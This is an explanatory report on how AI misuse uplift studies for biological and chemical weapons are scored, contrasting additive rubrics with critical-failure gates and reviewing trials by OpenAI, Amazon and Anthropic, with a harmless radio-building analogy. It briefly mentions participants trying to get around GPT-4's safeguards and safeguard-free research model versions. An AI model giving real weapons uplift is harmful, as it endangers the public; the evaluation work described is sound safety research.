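# Critical-failure gates and additive scoring in AI misuse uplift studies

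## What an uplift study grades and how a rubric turns it into a result

An uplift study is a controlled comparison of how well people do a task with an AI model and without it, or with a different model. Researchers who study misuse apply the method to harmful projects, especially making biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. Participants usually write a plan, and experts grade it against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. The "uplift" is the difference in grades between people who had the model and people who did not.

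Measured uplift depends on both the model and how the rubric scores plans. Some rubrics add up credit for everything a plan gets right, while others contain critical-failure gates, under which one fatal error fails the whole plan. The same plans can therefore score well on the first kind of rubric and fail on the second. AI developers use results from both kinds when they decide how to release a model.

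### The experiment

The design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. One arm gets the AI model, and the control arm uses whatever people had before, usually the internet. Because assignment is random, a difference between the arms that is too large to be luck probably comes from the model. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such work and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one of the studies were randomised trials that compared at least one arm using a language model with a control arm. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000. Seven studies examined worst-case misuse, and others covered subjects such as software engineering and medicine.

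*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several competing uses of the word "uplift". The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute applies it to the help that bad actors might get, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, applies it to changes from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. In a misuse trial, uplift is the result of the arm with the model minus the result of the control arm, which can be zero or negative.

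*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early OpenAI trial that has most of the usual parts of an uplift study. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people at student level. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five written tasks, one for each stage of a biological threat, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. An outside expert scored the answers on scales from 1 to 10, and a second expert confirmed the scores. Neither knew which participants had access to GPT-4. This precaution, called blinding, matters because a grader who expects the model to help may score its users' answers more generously.

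Other studies vary nearly every part of this design. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft one comprehensive plan, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work through eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, with several different models on offer. Amazon ran the largest plan-writing trial in this report, with 527 participants in three groups. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). One group had the model from the start, another never had it, and the third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. This let the researchers distinguish between help in writing a new plan and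 help in repairing an existing one.

Researchers can't recruit real terrorists, so they use stand-ins. For three of its four weapon types, Amazon's team wanted people who had taken at least one college-level course in a related subject but hadn't finished a degree in it. Participants in the control arm who have internet access can easily use a chatbot. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone in that arm who did, and in the expert group a proctor watched the screens.

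### Why experts grade plans and nobody carries them out

The first reason is that a study that let its participants carry out the plan would cause the harm it was meant to help prevent. Gupta and colleagues treat this constraint on the field as permanent, something better methods can ease but never remove. Even a written exercise needs care, so OpenAI built each of its five tasks around a different process and a different agent to keep any participant from learning a complete route to anything.

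Researchers can test people in a real laboratory using harmless procedures that require similar skills, and a few have done so. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts the time for ethical review, experiments and interpretation at weeks to months. Staff must also watch the participants throughout, both for safety and to collect data. A written plan takes hours or days, and nobody handles anything dangerous.

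An expert grading a written plan has to predict from the text alone whether it would work. OpenAI cautions that information by itself does not create a biological threat, and Anthropic, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for a real attempt, which would also depend on materials, persistence and practical know-how that people rarely write down. A good grade therefore means at most that an expert found no reason in the text why the plan should fail, and whether it means even that depends on the rubric.

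### One plan, two results

A harmful project involves a series of steps, most of them necessary. Gupta and colleagues list theirs explicitly, from acquiring resources through production to deployment, and have experts rate each step as well as the whole. Even a flawless account of production is useless to someone who cannot get the materials. Grading the steps one at a time produces several separate judgements, but the study needs a single result for the plan.

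A harmless project has the same structure. Suppose someone who has never built a radio writes a ten-step plan for a simple receiver. The plan covers the aerial, tuning coil, capacitor, diode, amplifier, battery, loudspeaker and box, among other things. Nine of the steps are right, but in the other, the writer mounts the loudspeaker and never connects it to the amplifier. A builder who follows the plan exactly ends up with a radio that makes no sound.

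The grader notes that nine steps are correct and the loudspeaker is not connected. If each step is worth ten points, the plan gets 90 out of 100. It fails if the rubric requires a receiver that would play. Both results rest on the same facts, so a second grader who agreed with the notes would still need to know which rubric applied before recording a result.

A rubric item is a step that the grader judges separately. Additive scoring sums or averages the item scores, so strength on one item can make up for weakness on another. Testing theory calls such a rule compensatory. Partial credit is the points a plan earns for the items it gets right even though others are wrong. A fatal error is a mistake or omission that would by itself stop the plan from working as written, and a critical-failure gate is a rubric item that checks for one. Under strict gating, a plan counts as a success only if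 it passes every gate, so the steps it gets right can't make up for a failed gate. Testing theory calls this rule conjunctive.

Both results are informative. The 90 shows that the writer knows most of what is needed to build a simple receiver and is missing only one wire, which is much closer to a working set than someone who scored 30. The failing result shows that the receiver would not work as described. Additive scoring measures how much of the necessary knowledge the answer contains, while strict gating measures whether the instructions would work. A misuse study could reasonably measure either.

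A designer who uses gates also has to decide which items should be gates, preferably before seeing any plans. Additive scoring lets the designer avoid that decision. The box is one of the ten steps too, but a radio with a badly made box still plays, so the loudspeaker connection should be a gate and the box should not. This is easy to decide for a radio, but in a long technical project with several possible routes, two competent experts may well disagree about which items should be gates.

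### Items, plans and arms

People use the word "score" for numbers at three levels of an uplift study, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The lowest level is the item score, the grader's judgement on one element of one plan. It may be a pass or fail, or a rating on a scale. Amazon's experts rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and the likelihood of success as a percentage. The next level is the combining rule, which turns a plan's item scores into a result for that plan. Additive scoring and strict gating are both combining rules. The top level is the arm statistic, which summarises all the plans in an arm. A study can report the mean score, the mean critical-failure count (the average number of gates a plan fails), or the working-plan share (the fraction of plans that pass every gate). The silent radio contributes a 90 to its arm's mean score and one failure to the critical-failure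 count, and it counts as a plan that doesn't work in the working-plan share.

Choices at one level do not determine the choices at the others. A rubric with only yes-or-no items is still additive if the grader counts the yeses. A low critical-failure count means that the average plan has few fatal errors, but it does not show how many plans have none.

The easiest mistake is to confuse a cut-off with a gate. Besides mean scores, OpenAI reported how many participants reached 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. That cut-off changes the arm statistic but not the combining rule. If the radio plans had been graded with an additive rubric and a cut-off of 80, the silent receiver would have counted as a success. OpenAI noted that, in principle, only a full 10 represented successful execution of a step, and that very few people scored 9 or 10 on four of the five tasks.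 Its combining rule did partly resemble a gate. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that category, because an early failure would have prevented later success. OpenAI then averaged the resulting scores and found that GPT-4 was associated with an increase of 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant. The small rise in accuracy that OpenAI found is therefore a change in the mean of partly gated scores.

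### What depends on the choice

A measure has construct validity if it captures what researchers want to know about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length, in which case higher scores don't show greater capability. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details, and could not tell whether they had found more information or only written more of it down. An additive rubric with many small items gives credit for each of those details. Gates offer limited protection against this problem, because someone who knows that a loudspeaker needs connecting but doesn't say so fails the gate along with someone who doesn't know.

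Developers act on these results. Amazon's team decided in advance that an average rating had to rise by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Gupta and colleagues report that, before wider release, Amazon trained the model against the kinds of help the study had identified and updated its content filter, and that a repeat of the test no longer crossed the threshold. The rule compared average ratings, which alone don't show whether a rule based on the share of working plans would have picked out the same domain.

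Anthropic switched on stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because its evaluations, including an uplift trial, no longer let it confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training towards such weapons. By 2026, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic accepted that the model had capabilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but acknowledged that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Such decisions draw on many sorts of evidence, but the less clear the judgement, the more it matters whether "the plans got better" means that they contained more correct steps or that more of them would work.

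Outsiders often cannot find out how a test was run. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that companies cite evaluation results to support important claims about risk, but many of their reports omit how the tests were run. They propose a reporting standard, mainly for automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge, under which developers would describe the scoring method and state which results would count for or against a dangerous capability. Reporting on uplift trials needs even more improvement. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that a model's published documentation often does not make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

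## Additive rubrics: how partial credit is given and summed

The designer of an additive rubric splits the task into items, chooses a scale and a weight for each one, and decides how to turn the total into a score. The study then compares the average scores between arms. All of these choices affect the measured uplift, including some that seem minor.

### Building the score

A long task splits naturally into stages. For OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, on ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Using separate tasks let them write rubrics with correct answers, which is hard for a completely open-ended exercise, and let OpenAI check whether GPT-4 helped at each stage. Within a stage, the designer lists what a good answer should contain. These lists can vary widely in length, from 1 to 22 criteria per question in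 the set of 48 biology questions described in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026).

Each item then needs a scale. On a pass/fail scale, an item earns one point if the answer satisfies it and zero otherwise. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale for a test in which an AI model writes code for a laboratory robot. A program checks criteria such as whether the code runs and whether the volumes and reagents are right, and awards partial credit for each one met. On a rating scale, such as OpenAI's 1 to 10 or Amazon's 11 points, the grader judges how well the answer satisfies each item, so a plan can earn partial credit within an item as well as across items.

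*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute grades step-by-step instructions that AI models write for scientific tasks. Each item is worth one to four points, depending on its importance and difficulty. These two criteria can call for different weights. For example, connecting a radio's loudspeaker takes only one wire, but the radio is silent without it, so the connection would get one point for difficulty and four for importance.

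Giving every item one point is also a weighting choice, because a stage with 22 items then counts 22 times as much as a stage with one, even if nobody intended that. Averaging scores within each stage and then across stages gives each stage equal weight.

Write xᵢ for a plan's score on item i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ for the weight of that item. The plan's total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

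Normalisation converts S to a percentage by dividing it by the sum of the weights, which is the highest possible total, and multiplying by 100. Pencharz and colleagues report their partial credits in the same way. For the silent radio, S is 90.

Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the uplift D, the difference between the arms' average totals, breaks up item by item:

D = Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − cᵢ)

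Here mᵢ is the average score on item i in the model arm, and cᵢ is the average in the control arm. For a pass/fail item, these averages are the shares of plans that pass. The equation holds exactly, whether or not plans that get one item right tend to get the others right.

Suppose a trial with radio plans produced the following invented results, with ten points for each of ten items.

| Items | Control arm, share correct | Model arm, share correct | Points added to the difference |
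|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, battery, volume knob, box | 60% each | 90% each | 4 × 10 × 0.30 = 12 |
| Coil, capacitor, diode, amplifier, earth wire | 50% each | 50% each | 0 |
| Loudspeaker connection | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| **Average total score** | **51 points** | **63 points** | **12** |

The model raised the average by 12 points, and the whole gain came from items that most of the control arm already got right. Gains on easy items count in full because, in the equation, only an item's weight can reflect how hard it is or whether the radio depends on it. If another 30% of plans include a proper box, the average rises by three points, the same as if another 30% connected the loudspeaker.

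An item that nearly everyone gets right in both arms adds almost nothing to D but still takes up some of the 100 points, so it makes the uplift look smaller. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for uninformative tasks in tests of AI models using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak respondents. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. Weighting all items equally dilutes such gains in the total score.

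### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI published its trial in January 2024. The model is long out of date, so the results no longer reflect current AI capabilities, but the trial remains one of the clearest public accounts of scoring by ratings and averages. Experts and students were analysed separately, so each arm had only 25 people.

Experts rated every answer for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the tacit information needed to carry them out) and innovation. They used rubrics that Gryphon Scientific based on an ideal answer to each task, and an automated grader checked their scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

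With GPT-4, completeness rose by 0.82 points out of 10 for experts and 0.41 for students. Accuracy rose by similar amounts, 0.88 and 0.25. Innovation scores were low in every group. Participants with GPT-4 didn't finish faster or find the tasks easier than those without it. The averages obscure some results for single stages. For example, students with GPT-4 were as accurate as experts without it in magnification and formulation.

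Experts seem to have gained more than students (0.88 versus 0.25), but the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. The difference in gains may therefore be due as much to the models as to the participants' expertise.

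None of these increases was statistically significant. OpenAI tested each measure, task and group separately. Because running more tests makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance, it applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold for significance by the number of tests. According to OpenAI, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have needed no correction. The finding therefore depended on whether OpenAI tested the scores for each stage separately or only their sum.

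OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and that the evidence for even this was inconclusive. It was wary of relying on statistical significance, because standard tests guard against false alarms, and in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. It was also not known how large an increase would be dangerous. The scale makes that harder to work out, because a rise of 0.88 points doesn't correspond to any particular number of workable plans.

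The simple sum doesn't quite describe OpenAI's accuracy scores, because a missed preliminary step also cost the later points in its category. For pass/fail steps in a fixed order, the total under such a rule is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₁x₂ + w₃x₁x₂x₃ + …

In a category of five steps worth two points each, someone who misses only the second step gets just the two points for the first, where a plain sum would give eight. If a model helps people with the second step, their scores for the last three may also rise, even though it didn't help with those. The points for each step then no longer show which steps the model helped with.

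Later trials with newer models have given mixed results. Novices have made large gains on written and computer-based tasks. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant difference in the share of participants who completed a whole workflow (5.2% with AI and 6.6% with only the internet) in a laboratory trial with 153 people in the summer of 2025.

### Partial credit in the 2026 study of novices

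The large gains come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Participants could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without the models. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding tasks in one condition only.

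Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues gave participants eight task sets, three of which required them to select all the correct statements from a list. Besides accuracy, the study measured edit distance, the number of statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer, which gives credit for being nearly right. On a virology troubleshooting test, accuracy was 0.277 with the models and 0.051 without. Participants with models also did better on edit distance in all three sets, so partial credit did not change the direction of the result here.

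The coding tasks came from Liu and colleagues' ABC-Bench and gave partial credit for each criterion. The task of designing DNA fragments for assembly produced the study's largest gap between scores with the models (0.778) and without them (0.167).

The one exception was a long virology challenge in six parts. People with the models averaged 0.534 and people without them 0.582, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, leaving less for a model to find. Graders again gave partial credit, marking answers against a list of criteria. In the sixth part, the participants' instructions mistakenly left out a section that accounted for three of the ten criteria, so graders marked participants out of seven. This normalisation can change a score substantially, since someone who met six criteria would get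 86% out of seven but 60% out of ten. AI models working alone had received the full instructions and were still marked out of ten, so Zhang and colleagues warn against a strict comparison between people and models on that part.

Refusals cause a similar problem. When a model working alone refused part of the virology challenge, Zhang and colleagues gave it zero. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals from their averages. Their average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on fragment design was 0.70, although the model refused at least half of the attempts. If refusals had counted as zeros, the average would have been about 0.35 or lower. Both figures are useful, because the higher one describes the quality of the answers the model gave and the lower one is closer to what a user could expect.

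Liu and colleagues gave the same tasks to biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience, who averaged 0.33 on fragment design and 0.20 on the robot task. Before scoring, the researchers corrected simple syntax errors in the biologists' code, such as wrong indentation, which can stop a program from running. Correcting these errors makes sense if the aim is to measure what people know about the task, but not if it is to find out whether their code would work as submitted.

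### RAND's rubrics and the order of steps

In the RAND report *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues asked 11 AI models to write instructions for common laboratory techniques. They also built an automated grader, which matched human experts in preliminary checks. They list clarity and the sequence of steps among the problems they still had to solve in designing rubrics.

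Order is difficult to score with any checklist. Suppose a radio plan contains all ten correct steps, but puts gluing the box shut at step three and fitting the battery inside it at step eight. A grader who ticks off the items will award all 100 points, although nobody could follow the plan as written. The designer can write the order into the item ("fits the battery before closing the box"), but must then anticipate every pair of steps whose order matters. The alternative is to make credit for later steps depend on earlier ones, as OpenAI did. That works when the steps have one natural order, but it penalises people who find another valid one.

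The 48 biology questions that Dev and colleagues describe come from this work. Three biologists with doctorates graded each answer on a scale specific to the question, and Dev and colleagues treated the average of their grades as the correct grade. They then tried several ways to have an AI model reproduce that average. One used the simplest form of partial credit, in which the model gave each criterion a zero or a one and the sum became the grade. In another, the model read the whole rubric and gave a single grade.

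Grading item by item seemed to help a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose average error fell from 26% of the scale with a single grade to 16%. The larger GPT-4.1 had an error of 14% item by item and 12% with a single grade. Dev and colleagues caution that these differences may be due to chance. For student essays and AI responses to harmful requests, they also broke the rubric into smaller criteria and had an algorithm choose the weights that best matched grades on artificial examples. The resulting rubrics did worse on real answers than the best of the other methods. This suggests that adding criteria and tuning their weights doesn't necessarily make grades more accurate, at least when the grader is an AI model.

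### Why researchers add up the points

Pencharz and colleagues award partial credit because their main score, which runs from 0 to 10, sometimes hides large differences between plans. The grader stops at the first level whose requirements the plan fails to meet, so two plans that lack the same critical component might both get 2. If each writer added the component, one plan might rise to 3 and the other to 8. Partial credit separates the two plans, which matters in a study of misuse because the second writer is one correction away from a plan that could work.

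Partial credit also helps when a task is too hard for everyone. If no plan in either arm would work, the share of working plans is zero in both, and a model that taught novices most of the steps would look no different from a useless one. A developer who wants early warning needs to see average scores climb from 10 to 50 before anyone writes a working plan.

Additive scores also make better use of small samples. Suppose a study has two arms of 25 people, the size of OpenAI's groups, and nobody in the control arm writes a working plan. At least six people in the model arm would have to write one for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If the researchers compare average scores instead, and scores in each arm have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, a gap of between 11 and 12 points is enough.

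That doesn't help a trial that is too small. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. A significant difference in average scores is also not the same as a significant difference in working plans. The 12-point gain in the invented radio trial would just reach statistical significance, but it came entirely from aerials, batteries, knobs and boxes.

Because the difference between arms can be broken down by item, researchers can also see where a model helped. A developer might respond differently to a model that helps people find materials than to one that helps them with production. But a claim about each stage needs its own test, and correcting for multiple tests, as OpenAI did, makes each test harder to pass. Researchers can limit this loss of statistical power by naming the one or two stages they care about most before they collect data.

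### When one item stands in for another

Adding up item scores assumes that success on some items can make up for failure on others, and the weights determine by how much. Suppose the designer of the radio rubric recognises that the loudspeaker connection matters most and gives it four points. The box gets one, and the other eight items get two each, for a maximum of 21. A plan that is perfect except for the missing connection scores 17 out of 21, or 81%. So does a plan that connects the loudspeaker but leaves out the earth wire and the volume knob. The first radio would be silent, while the second would play, if not very well. A study arm in which every plan was of the first kind would have the same average score as one in which every plan was of the second.

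This would be reasonable in an electronics exam, but in a set of instructions a better aerial can't make up for the missing wire. Each item also adds the same number of points whatever else is in the plan, so a writer who correctly explains how to connect the loudspeaker to the amplifier gets full points for that item even if the plan never includes an amplifier.

Length can have a similar effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, as in OpenAI's trial, people with access to the models wrote longer responses, by about 38 words on average, and slightly less clear ones. If graders don't penalize mistakes, errors in the extra text don't lower the score. A designer can subtract points for errors, but correct statements elsewhere can still offset the deductions.

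Heavier weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. To bring the silent radio's score down to 50%, the loudspeaker connection would need 17 points, as many as the other nine items combined. The radio also needs its amplifier, and two items can't each outweigh everything else combined. The designer could give every essential item a very large weight and set a pass mark that no plan could reach without all of them. The pass mark would then work as a set of gates, but in the average score, points for one item would still make up for points lost on another.

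## Critical-failure gates and the trials that use them

If a plan fails a critical-failure gate, it fails overall, however many points it earns elsewhere. Much of the public evidence about gates in uplift studies comes from Anthropic, which describes its trials in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Those six included OpenAI, whose trial of GPT-4 was by then a year and a half old.

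### What makes an item a gate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a rubric with 18 gates, each an error that "would guarantee failure of the end-to-end procedure". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which covers an earlier round of the same trial, makes the weaker claim that a single critical failure "would likely result in a non-viable protocol".

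The two wordings call for different lists. If an error has to guarantee failure, the list can include only mistakes that nobody could overcome. If it only has to make failure likely, the list can also include mistakes that a lucky or resourceful person might overcome, so a plan with one such mistake may still have a small chance of working. Anthropic counted failures out of 18 in both cards, so the list may not have changed, even though the cards differ on what one failure means for a plan.

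To test whether an item is a gate, the designer imagines a plan that gets only that item wrong and asks whether it would still work. The answer depends on what "work" means. If the radio only has to make some recognisable sound, the gates are the diode, the amplifier, the battery and the loudspeaker connection. The aerial, coil and capacitor are not gates, because a crude set close to a powerful transmitter can pick up something without proper ones. If the listener has to be able to choose a station, those three become gates too. The box, the volume knob and the earth wire are not gates in either case. Two experts who disagree about a gate may actually disagree about the goal, so the designer should settle the goal before sorting the items.

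A gate that describes a function leaves room for routes the designer didn't think of, but the grader then needs enough expertise to recognise them. "Connects the loudspeaker to the amplifier" would fail a plan that uses headphones, although headphones work. "Connects the amplifier to something that turns its output into sound" would pass a plan that uses either one and still fail the silent radio.

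The rubric for Mythos Preview combines 18 gates with 96 points, so each protocol gets both a score and a list of fatal errors. Anthropic gives the number of gates but not their content, which is sensible because a list of the mistakes that ruin a dangerous procedure would tell readers which steps to get right. But without that list, most outside experts cannot check whether every error on it is really fatal or whether any fatal errors are missing.

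### How a grader decides that a plan has failed

Some failures are obvious, such as a radio plan that never mentions a battery or connects one backwards. Vague plans are harder to judge. If a plan says "attach the loudspeaker" but not what to attach it to, an electronics engineer would know what to do, but a beginner might not. The rubric therefore has to specify what knowledge the grader may assume in the person carrying out the plan. If the grader imagines an expert, few plans will fail for vagueness, because an expert could fill nearly any gap. In a study of novices, it makes more sense to imagine someone with about the same training as the writer.

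The rubric also needs a rule for steps that a plan leaves out. Without one, a grader who looks for evidence that a step is right will fail the plan, while a grader who looks only for mistakes will pass it. If graders look only for mistakes, the shortest plans will have the fewest failures. Long plans can contradict themselves. If one paragraph says to connect the loudspeaker to the correct terminal and a later one says to connect it to the wrong one, the grader has to decide which instruction the builder would follow.

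One mistake can also cause a plan to fail several gates. If a plan omits the amplifier, the loudspeaker has nothing to connect to, so a strict grader could record two failures and a lenient grader one. The plan fails either way, but the critical-failure count changes. A designer who intends to report counts can avoid this by telling graders to record each mistake only under the first gate it causes the plan to fail.

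A plan that passes every gate could still fail. Anthropic cautions that even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a significant gap between the text and its execution, because the laboratory work is difficult for experts too.

### Two ways to report the result

Number the gates from 1 to K. For each plan, let gᵢ be 1 if the plan passes gate i and 0 if it fails. The simplest result records whether the plan has any failure at all:

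W = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₖ

W is 1 only if the plan passes every gate, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. This is strict gating. The critical-failure count adds up the failures instead:

F = (1 − g₁) + (1 − g₂) + … + (1 − gₖ)

Averaging W over a whole arm gives the working-plan share, and averaging F gives the mean critical-failure count.

Suppose four people write radio plans, and the rubric has seven gates. One plan passes them all, two plans fail one gate each, and the last fails six. A plan must pass every gate to count as working, so the working-plan share is 25%. The mean number of failed gates is (0 + 1 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 2. If the fourth writer improves and fails only two gates, the mean drops to 1, but the working-plan share stays at 25%.

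The count of critical failures is an additive score in which every gate has the same weight. Under the rubric, any one of these failures is fatal to a plan, yet a plan with one failure does better on the mean count than a plan with six. That is useful for tracking progress, but it means that a trial can use gates without strict gating. Most of Anthropic's published trials have done this or something close to it.

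### Planning trials: scores of 24% to 91%, and no plan without a fatal error

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm could use only basic internet resources, and the other arm also had a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and others came from Sepal, an outside contractor. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

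The company based its main threshold on the additive score. An average of 80% in the model arm would indicate that the model needed ASL-3 protections, the level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. An average below 50% would suggest that people had got several key steps wrong. In the model arms, contractors averaged 50% and employees 57%, so neither group reached 80% or fell below 50%. One employee scored 91%.

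Nobody in either arm produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Even the plan that scored 91% contained at least one mistake that would have stopped it from working. Anthropic gave this as a reason for judging that the model's total uplift was still limited, and released the model under the lower level of protection. The company also warned that its next model might well need the higher level.

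The next round came in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and used a similar design. Anthropic recruited eight to ten people per group through Sepal and another contractor, Mercor, and let those in the model arms use the models' research tools and extended reasoning. Deloitte again did the grading.

| Model | Control arm, average score | Model arm, average score | Ratio | Plans without a critical failure |
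|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, contractors | 24% | 50% | about 2.1 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, employees | 27% | 57% | about 2.1 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | none |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | none |

The last column has the same entry in every row. Anthropic charted the critical failures beside the raw scores but did not give an average count in the text. In a later article, Anthropic said that people with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than those with only the internet. The additive score rose and critical failures fell, but the share of working plans stayed at zero.

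Anthropic judged the results by the ratio of the model arm's average score to the control arm's. Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The control arm averaged 25%, so even a perfect score in the model arm would have produced a ratio of only 4, below the upper threshold. The maximum possible ratio of additive scores falls as the control arm's average rises. Anthropic also had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which may have been meant to address this limit.

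Opus 4 was below the lower mark as well. Anthropic nevertheless considered 2.53 close enough to 2.8 that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, and switched them on. Every plan had contained a fatal error, but that had also been true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which didn't get those protections. The additive score was higher for Opus 4, and the new model also did better in outside experts' assessments and automated evaluations. In this case Anthropic didn't treat the absence of a working plan as enough to show that the model was safe.

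The ratio also depended on the version of the rubric. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was about 2.1 in the original grading and 1.53 under the updated rubric Deloitte had adopted by May. That drop is larger than the difference between 1.53 and the 1.70 for Sonnet 4, a newer model. Trials of successive models are therefore comparable only if graders apply the same rubric to all the plans.

### The virology protocol trial

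The planning trials covered a whole route to a weapon, while Anthropic's next series tested a single difficult stage with participants who had much more training. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent expertise had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric.

The Opus 4.5 card gives two thresholds that Anthropic set in advance, and meeting either would have been an important signal of growing capability. The additive threshold required the model arm's average score to be more than twice the control arm's. The gate-based threshold required the model arm to average fewer than 4.5 critical failures, or 25% of the 18 gates. Anthropic called these thresholds highly conservative because a single failure would probably ruin a protocol and because a written protocol may be a poor guide to laboratory work.

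Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the additive mark of twice the control arm's score. People who used it averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.97 times the control score. That ratio implies a control average of about 0.339, and an average of 0.334 would have met the mark. Participants had four days, compared with two in the earlier Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic says the extra time raised the control arm's scores. Opus 4.5 missed the critical-failure mark by more, with an average of 5.8 critical failures.

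Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 then changed the threshold. To cross it, the model arm now had to average fewer than 1.8 failures, or 10% of the 18, but no longer had to show a doubling of the score. After more analysis and expert advice, Anthropic had decided that the new figure better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. The change made the threshold harder for a model to cross, but it didn't affect the result for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, which averaged more failures than either the old or the new limit.

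The new threshold changed the result for the next model, Mythos Preview. In the trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. That would have met the old threshold of 4.5, but it was far above the new one, which required an average under 1.8. The twelve participants made about 52 critical failures in total, when the new threshold would have allowed at most 21.

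| Model used | Days allowed | Average score (0 to 1) | Mean critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not stated | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | not stated | 4.3 |

The number of fatal errors and the average score don't always move together. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the average score hardly changed, but the number of fatal errors fell by nearly two. Opus 4.6 did worse than its immediate predecessor on both measures, although Anthropic found it at least as capable in most of its other biology tests.

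Differences between the trials could explain some of this. According to Anthropic, participants in the Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups all had 16 hours to work on the task, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread those hours over four days and the others over three. An extra day gives people more chance to rest, reread their work and notice mistakes within the same working hours. The groups were also small, with ten people using Opus 4.6 and another ten using Opus 4.5, so one or two unusually careful participants could noticeably shift an average.

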